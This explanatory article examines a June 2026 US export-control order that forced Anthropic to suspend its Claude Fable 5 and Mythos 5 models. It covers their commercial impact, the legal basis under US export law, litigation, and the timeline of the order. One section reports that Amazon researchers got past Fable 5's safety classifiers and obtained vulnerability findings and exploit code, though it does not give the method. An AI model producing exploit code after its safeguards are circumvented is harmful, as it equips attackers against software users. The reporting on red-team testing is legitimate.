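# Export controls on frontier AI models and their commercial effect on the developer

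## AI models, export controls and how developers earn money

Export controls on frontier AI models are government rules that limit which foreigners may obtain or use the most capable AI systems. Governments have long controlled exports of weapons and machine tools, and more recently they have restricted advanced chips such as Nvidia's. The United States first applied these controls to a commercial AI model on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the San Francisco company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the order within three weeks. Whether such a restriction harms or even helps the developer depends on how the developer sells the model and exactly what the government forbids.

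### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest generally available model in June 2026, and the company has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Most frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text or images and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Training adjusts a model's weights, a huge set of numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's help or consent.

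Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer then has no technical means of charging for each use on other people's machines, and it cannot recall the copies.

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on computers it controls or rents, and sells access to the models over the internet. People can type into an app. Businesses can connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a bank's customer-service program, for example, send Claude thousands of automatic requests an hour. This access is easy to withdraw. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and had switched off both models by the end of the night.

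Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also resell models. Amazon's cloud division offers Claude in two forms (AWS, 2026). Amazon Bedrock keeps the customer's data inside Amazon's systems, while Anthropic runs the Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon bills the customer. Google and Microsoft sell Claude too. These resellers also have other financial stakes in the developer. Fortune (2026) put the paper value of Amazon's holding in Anthropic at about $74 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade.

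### Subscriptions and tokens

Developers measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that language models read and write. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and input (what the customer sends) costs less than output (what the model writes). Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 at its launch. The newer Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

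At those rates, a lawyer who sends in a 20,000-token contract and gets back a 2,000-token summary pays 16 cents for the reading and 8 cents for the writing. A model that works by itself for days on a large codebase might read 50 million tokens and write 2 million, which would cost $480 before any discount for text it reads repeatedly.

Individuals mostly pay a flat monthly fee. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a starting price of $100 for the larger Claude Max plan. Heavy use of an expensive model within the plan's limits raises the developer's costs but not its income.

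Businesses that pay by use accounted for about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported these figures from the company's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public. Many of these businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than it earned in the following three months. An interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. A restricted developer can therefore lose revenue quickly, since customers who lose access to a model can switch to a rival within days.

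### Why computing capacity limits sales

Every token takes time on specialised chips. A developer whose chips are all in use cannot take on more work without slowing down or turning away other customers. Computing power, or "compute", is Anthropic's largest expense. It came to $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

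Because of the shortage, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with access through its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay by use. It promised to extend this period only if capacity allowed. So even without a government order, Anthropic did not plan to sell Fable 5 to everyone on the same terms.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this spending, together with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme, turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Buying compute years ahead is cheaper but commits the company to future payments. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion,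 nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it owes much of its cloud bill regardless of customer demand.

How much a restriction costs a developer therefore depends heavily on how busy its chips are. When demand exceeds capacity, the developer can use the chips freed by a banned model to run its other models or train the next one, so it loses less than the banned model's sales. When it has spare capacity, it still pays rent on the idle chips, and lost sales reduce its profit almost dollar for dollar.

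### Export controls, licences and deemed exports

An export control forbids sending an item, or access to it, to certain foreigners without a government licence. The item can be a machine, a drawing or software, and the control applies however it is sent. EXIM, the US government's export credit agency, counts items that someone uploads or even mentions in a phone call as exports, along with machinery that a company ships to its own subsidiary. An engineer in Ohio who emails a controlled design to a colleague in the firm's Munich office has exported it.

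In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on "dual-use" items, meaning commercial goods that also have military uses. Infrared cameras are an example, because they help firefighters see through smoke and soldiers see in the dark.

A licence is the government's permission for an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. Whether the camera maker needs one depends on the camera's technical characteristics, the country it is going to, who will use it and what for. The maker might be able to sell to a fire brigade in one country without a licence but have to apply for one before selling the same camera in another. BIS says that relatively few dual-use exports require a licence. BIS's *About Licensing* defines licence exceptions as standing authorisations to export under stated conditions without applying for a licence.

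Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of a camera maker that shows controlled infrared technology to a Chinese engineer at its American laboratory. The government may regulate the meeting as though the company had sent the technology to China. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the engineer's home country. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States. Employers encounter it most often, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*.

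These definitions developed around goods, blueprints and source code. BIS regulations define a "release" as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either. Someone who asks Claude a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, so it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as a release.

### Four kinds of restriction

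Public argument about "restricting" a model often runs together measures that have little in common commercially.

| Restriction | Who decides | Who loses access | What the developer can still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exporting weights | Government | Foreigners who would hold a copy of the model | Remote access, at home and abroad |
| Ban on remote use by foreigners | Government | Foreign users, and possibly everyone if the developer cannot tell users apart | The model to confirmed domestic users; other models to all |
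| Government request to delay or narrow a launch | Government asks, developer agrees | Everyone outside the agreed group, for a time | The model to the agreed group; older models to all |
| Developer's own limited release | Developer | Everyone the developer has not selected | The model to chosen customers; older models to all |

A ban on exporting weights would barely affect the ordinary sales of a company like Anthropic, which does not give customers its weights. It could still matter if the company or its cloud partners wanted to run copies in foreign data centres. The ban would affect the developer of an open-weight model much more, because anyone, including foreigners, can download the weights. BIS's published regulations contain a provision on "AI Model weights", but this does not show whether anyone enforces it.

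The June order banned remote use by foreign nationals, both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. American customers therefore lost access to models that the order allowed them to use. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

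Two months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had voluntarily limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies under a scheme called Project Glasswing. It judged the model's skill at finding software flaws too dangerous for general release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company then added safeguards and put Fable 5 on general sale in June. A limited release still earns money. Quartz (2026) gives the price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's launch price.

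Government requests are the hardest kind to identify from outside, because a company may have its own reasons for doing what officials want. For example, when the government lifted the June controls, Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by MLex (2026) that it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations and would coordinate with the government on widening access. But Anthropic had planned to limit Mythos 5 to a small group anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining restriction came from the government and how much from the company.

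### Compared with what?

The central empirical question is whether an export restriction makes the developer earn more or less than it would have without one, and over what period. The answer may depend on whether the government restricts the developer's rivals too.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, and comparing the months before and after it is a poor substitute. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The 47% rise in the third quarter could be used to argue that the June order did no harm, or that it did, since revenue had more than doubled in the second. If revenue had kept growing at the second quarter's rate, it would have reached about $28 billion in the third, which implies a shortfall of some $11 billion. If it had grown by the same dollar amount as in the second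 quarter, the shortfall would be about $1.4 billion. The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline, and neither figure isolates the effect of the order. The order was in force only from 12 June until about the end of that month, so almost all of that period fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew faster.

Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the slower third quarter the biggest open question about the company's finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers several explanations: customers disliked Fable's data-retention rules and some of Anthropic's other models, OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive, and demand may dip in summer. Any of these could have slowed growth even without government action.

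One better method is to compare forecasts from just before and just after the event, because little else has had time to change. The forecasting company FutureSearch did this for Anthropic's planned share sale. Its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to about 78% after the ban. This isolates the ban's effect better than comparing two quarters of revenue, but it measures only what a forecaster believed. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, nearly seven months before the forecast's cutoff date.

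The baseline also has to include limits that the developer would have set for itself. A ban costs the developer less if it had planned to release the model to a few dozen partners than if it had planned to release it to everyone. Sales that the developer didn't have the chips to serve are not losses caused by the ban.

How much a ban reduces a developer's revenue depends on the period measured and on whether rivals are banned too, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model earns $100 million a week and a government bans it for three weeks. Customers move 60% of their use to the developer's older model at half the price, which was the ratio between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and take the rest to a competitor. The developer recovers $90 million of the $300 million and loses $210 million. If customers who made up a tenth of sales never come back, it loses another $10 million a week, and after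 21 weeks those losses equal the loss during the ban. Now suppose the government also bans the rivals' best models, and 90% of use stays with the developer's older model because there is nothing better to switch to. The loss during the ban drops to $165 million, and fewer customers have a reason to try a competitor's product.

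## How US export law can reach an AI model

The legal power that officials choose partly determines how long a ban lasts and whether it covers rivals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used powers that Congress designed for machines, blueprints and source code. Those powers let officials stop one company's exports overnight, but it is much less certain that they cover a person in Toronto typing a question into Claude.

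### From the statute to a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for US controls on dual-use goods, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). BIS implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The definitions in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) limit the power to control exports. The Act covers "items", which are commodities, software and technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Exporting includes sending an item abroad and deemed exports to foreign persons inside the country. Foreign persons include companies organised abroad and individuals who are not citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees. Much of the dispute about AI models arises because the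 definition of items does not include services.

An exporter can need a licence for two main reasons. The first is that the item is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN) and the need for a licence depends on the destination. The second is the item's user or intended use, which can require a licence even if the item is not on any list. A company can generally sell an ordinary office printer to a hotel in Shanghai without a licence, but it needs one to sell the same printer to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

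Congress attached conditions to these powers in the Act's statement of policy. The government should use controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy, and only to the extent necessary. The system should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The statement also warns that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same item. A confidential letter that takes effect on arrival is hard to reconcile with some of these conditions. But a company would struggle to enforce them in court, because section 4821 of the Act exempts export control decisions from the judicial review that applies to most federal agencies. A challenger usually has to argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers or violated the Constitution.

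Few companies would ignore a control while disputing it, because a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to control AI models explicitly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, which would take about 39 days on 30,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. BIS used training compute as a rough proxy for what a model could do.

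The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule barred developers from sending covered weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in a favoured group of allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. BIS exempted open-weight models, for which a licence requirement would achieve little because anyone can already download them.

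In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. BIS had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to make the rescission formal, and Jenner & Block reported that the agency planned to do so shortly.

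BIS seems never to have repealed the Diffusion Rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, published by the law firm Mayer Brown on 30 June 2026, described the rule as one the administration had a policy of not enforcing, rather than one it had repealed. The provision on model weights in BIS's published regulations also suggests that the rule was not repealed. Other lawyers treat the rule as gone. If the text still stands, Commerce might be able to revive the control on weights simply by announcing that it will enforce it.

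A control on weights could not cut off Anthropic's users, however. For that, officials needed something broader.

### Is-informed letters

BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new federal rule. BIS had earlier used these "is-informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

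Those earlier letters were narrow. They typically required a chip or equipment maker to get a licence to supply particular Chinese customers, and often came before a public rule on the same subject, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national. It would stay in force until BIS replaced it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

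The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did, four days after Anthropic received it. Commerce had cited two legal grounds.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act covers emerging and foundational technologies. According to the text on FindLaw, it requires the Secretary of Commerce to control such technologies and allows "interim controls", including those imposed by telling a particular exporter to get a licence. That is close to a description of an is-informed letter. The Act does not define "emerging" or "foundational", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* points out, so the section's scope is very broad.

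The Secretary's power covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up an interagency process for deciding which technologies are essential to national security. That process must include a public comment period. Commerce would have a much stronger case if it could show that the agencies had already identified frontier models through that process. Otherwise, it would have to argue that an interim control can come before identification, which seems reasonable in an emergency but has little clear support in the text.

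The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a group of embargoed states. The agencies it lists include Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau.

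Mayer Brown thinks the worry had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the letter also applied to a Canadian accountant in Boston. Under the deemed-export rule, the accountant's access would count as an export to Canada, which section 744.22 does not name. Commerce's best answer is that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Russian officer could use a Canadian account, and if Anthropic cannot tell the two users apart, every foreign account carries some of the risk. But the regulation refers to "specific" exports, and it is hard to see how all use by nearly eight billion people fits that description. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

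Relying on section 744.22 also creates a practical problem for the developer, because BIS reviews licence applications under it with a "presumption of denial". That presumption makes sense for sales to the GRU, but on paper it would also apply to Anthropic's request to let a British hospital use Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had much more reason to negotiate with the government than to file thousands of applications.

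### Is a model "technology"?

In export law, technology mostly means know-how. A jet engine is a commodity, and the drawings and instructions for building it are technology. Someone who classifies an AI model as technology has to identify what the model provides know-how for.

Mayer Brown says that Commerce did not identify in its letter any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use. The firm adds that if Commerce meant the models themselves to be the controlled technology, it had never before treated a model that way, as opposed to its weights or source code. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so the drafters did not add it to cover AI models like Claude.

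The distinction between a model and its weights has large commercial consequences, even though the weights are most of what a model is. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law, because someone who copies them has the technology. A control on weights would restrict Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some it might need to fix a safety problem, but not its customers. Commerce used the vaguer word "model", which allowed it to cover the running service as well.

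Officials could also have classified certain answers as technology. If Fable 5 wrote working code for breaking into a hospital's network, that code might count as information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to whoever asked. This theory, which Rozenshtein raises, fits the danger that worried the government. It would also restrict much less, because an answer such as a summary of a lease is not technology for anything on the control list. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter applied the licence requirement to the two models by name and mentioned no category of answers. It would also be hard for a company to apply for a licence to export an answer that does not exist yet.

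Commerce could instead classify a model as software, since software is an item in its own right, but that would create a new problem inside the United States. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. A finished model is probably closer to object code, in which case letting a French student in California use it would not be a deemed export.

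### Is remote access an export?

When a user in Toronto sends Claude a question, the model may be running on a computer in Virginia, and only text comes back. Whether Anthropic has exported anything is the most important legal question for a company that sells access to its models, because nearly all its foreign revenue depends on the answer.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. In the 2009 opinion, it regarded renting out computing power as a service rather than an item. Advisory opinions do not bind the department forever, but Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry relied on these three, and that they were still on BIS's website after Commerce sent its letter.

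BIS took a similar position when it revised its definitions in 2016. It explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because the technology has not been revealed. A Claude user does not see the underlying technology even briefly.

The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copied some of Claude's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions. If enough answers add up to a partial copy of the model, access does leak technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with the example of object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly work backwards from object code to source code, but the EAR does not treat handing over object code as a release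 of the source.

That comparison may underrate distillation, which can be cheap and automatic. Even so, distillation would at most show that extracting a model's abilities with a large number of queries is an export, not that answering one question about a tax form is. A control aimed at distillation would limit bulk use and block suspicious accounts, which is much narrower than banning every foreigner.

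Some export lawyers sympathise more with the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive because, if officials believe a safeguard bypass could give foreigners hacking abilities, the careful course is to stop access first and settle the technical facts later. This is a strong argument about how to handle an emergency, but it does not settle whether Congress gave Commerce power over access. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework "plausible" overall but also thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export. Anthropic's ordinary customers were probably not receiving exports, judging by the wording of the Act and BIS's past statements.

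Anthropic had another possible defense, which is that the EAR do not apply to software its owner has published. Anthropic never published Fable 5 in the usual sense, because it kept the weights. But Commerce's theory strengthens the defense, because if answering a question releases the model, then for three days in June Anthropic released Fable 5 to anyone who wanted to pay. Commerce would have to explain why that access counts as an export but not as publication. It could point to Anthropic's terms of use, which restrict what customers do with the service. The defense would not help with Mythos 5, which only a small group could use.

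If Commerce is right about access, its power extends far beyond two models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check where their software calls a controlled model. For example, a retailer in Chicago might use a help-desk program that sends each ticket to Fable 5. If a contractor in India opens a ticket, the retailer could be making an export without knowing which model its supplier uses. Mayer Brown adds that the same reasoning could cover other cloud products, especially security tools that find software flaws.

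### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. This would give BIS a power it appears to have already assumed. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill deals with foreign persons who use a controlled item remotely over a network, when that use poses a serious risk to national security.

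The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to its Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate passage as pending. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

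Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power. The Senate version's sponsors said when they introduced it that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This is useful evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and judges are wary of reading much into bills that have not become law.

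Even if the bill passes, it would cover remote access only to items already under US jurisdiction. Commerce would still need to show that a model is such an item, and the foreign user would need to pose a serious risk. A worldwide ban could fail the risk requirement.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a small company that built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June 2026 in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and to restore its access during the case. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has placed outside the president's emergency powers.

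To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Legion's complaint cited a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion said that each day without the model threatened its survival, although Thubron notes in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

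The government could contest causation, because it had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners and Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans as well. Legion was partly protected against this argument because the order directly covered its employees in Canada. Reports differ on whether Legion itself is American or Canadian, which matters because a company organised in Canada would be a foreign person under the Act. Anthropic was not a party to the case, so a victory for Legion would have allowed but not required Anthropic to restore Fable 5.

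Commerce lifted the controls about a week after Legion sued. That gave Legion most of what it wanted and probably removed the reason for a quick ruling. Courts can still decide a dispute that has ended if the government could easily repeat its action, as it could here. But there is no known ruling in the case, so the remote-access question remains open. Developers have to plan as if the government has this power, even though it may not, because a company that disobeys a letter risks prosecution if it is wrong about the law.

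### The voluntary framework and "licensing in practice"

Ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that took a milder approach, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

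Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model first. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the scheme voluntary in form but noted how much machinery it created.

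The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance system for new AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the government's later conduct a "stark contradiction" of this promise in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). That is a fair description of the policy, but the conduct is legally consistent with the order. The limit applies only to what the section itself authorises, and another part of the order preserves any authority a department already has by law. Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act, so it did not need authority from the order.

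The argument that the United States now in effect licenses AI models rests largely on OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the ban on Anthropic's models. It instead released it to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

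No published law required OpenAI to wait, but Commerce had just shut down a competitor's best models with a letter, and OpenAI could reasonably expect the same if it refused. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had actually set up involuntary preapproval. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose politics are quite different, reached a similar view in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it.

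The label calls for caution. Commerce has used export controls against one developer's models and has since withdrawn them. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The voluntary scheme can also miss things that a true licensing system would catch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers might decline to take part, or that officials might define covered models too narrowly.

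Informal approval can be worse for a developer than a licence. A company that applies for an ordinary export licence knows roughly what the rules are and receives an official decision. Under the present arrangement, the framework's terms are not public, and a developer has no clear way to appeal if officials ask it to wait. It can plan a launch date, book computing capacity and sign up customers, then learn in the final week before launch that only 20 of those customers may have the model.

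### The EU, the UK and China

Other governments have powers that they could use on models, although each would face its own version of the access question.

The European Union's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, defines exports to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. National authorities grant export licences, and they can require one for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be headed for certain weapons programmes or, in embargoed countries, military uses. This power is similar to the US is-informed letter but narrower. The EU has no general equivalent of the US rule on foreigners inside the country. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the European market, including a foreign one.

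British export law works in much the same way. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control any transfer of technology, including electronic transfers, and add new items by order without a new Act. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets them block a foreign buyer from acquiring a British AI company or, in some cases, its software.

China's government may have the clearest authority over remote access, because its Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technology. The law also applies when Chinese people or companies provide controlled items to foreigners, and it allows temporary controls of up to two years on items not yet on a control list. Since 2020, China has separately restricted exports of some AI technologies, including systems that recommend content to users. But many leading Chinese models have open weights, and the government cannot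 recall copies foreigners have already downloaded.

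## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Both were offline by Friday night. The company and the government agree on most of the dates, but not on how serious the security problem was or whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

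### A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards

Only its safeguards kept Fable 5 from offering the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important of these safeguards, a set of smaller AI systems called classifiers that check requests and answers and block any that look like help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. For example, a programmer who asked Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in her own shop's login page might be refused. The company expected that most people who fooled the classifiers would get only this kind of low-risk help.

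Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger it posed to banks. According to people familiar with Amazon, Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models were a concern, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least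 five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. Anthropic had started Project Glasswing in April with 12 American partners and added about 40 more American companies. It later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

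The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding may better explain the timing of the order than why officials wanted one.

### Friday 12 June

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since Herrera and Nolan's source said no warning came before the ultimatum.

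The deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m. with the models still running. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held calls with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. He argued that the bypass was simple and that other companies' models could do the same things. Politico reported that the officials were "unmoved", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

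Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed the licence requirement and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The licence requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could have partly complied with the restriction on destinations by blocking internet connections from outside the United States. The restriction on foreign persons was much harder to comply with, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A German engineer in Boston who pays with an American credit card looks the same to Anthropic as an American customer there. Even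 a passport check would wrongly shut out permanent residents.

Business customers made this even harder. When a bank's software sends Claude a request, Anthropic can tell which bank is paying but not necessarily which employee typed the question, or whether a person typed it at all. To keep the model available to Americans, Anthropic would have needed thousands of customers to sort their staff by nationality that evening.

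The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Keeping Fable 5 running while locking out some of the people who maintain it would have been awkward and might have slowed the repair that officials wanted.

The company had only a few hours to comply and faced the threat of prosecution, so the safe option was to switch everything off, as officials had demanded at 1 p.m. With a few weeks' notice, it could probably have kept some sales by asking selected customers to certify that only Americans would use the model. The administration may well have wanted a worldwide shutdown, although Lutnick did not order one.

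### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and was formerly the White House's AI "czar", set out the administration's case on X on Saturday. In his account, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both sides found the bypass, and the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and the government "reluctantly" imposed the control. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He presented this as his belief, based on conversations with people inside and outside government, so the account is partly second-hand.

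Anonymous officials were harsher. One told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Another blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An official also said Anthropic had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the first call contained only a request to take Fable 5 down, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

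Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running after officials asked it to stop, but it is much less clear whether Anthropic also refused to repair the safeguards. It announced the repair 18 days later, which suggests that nobody could have finished it in 90 minutes, so in practice "fix it or withdraw it" meant withdrawing it, at least for a while. The administration still has a fair complaint, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass. Anthropic could have paused sales for a weekend while it investigated, which in hindsight would have cost far less than what followed.

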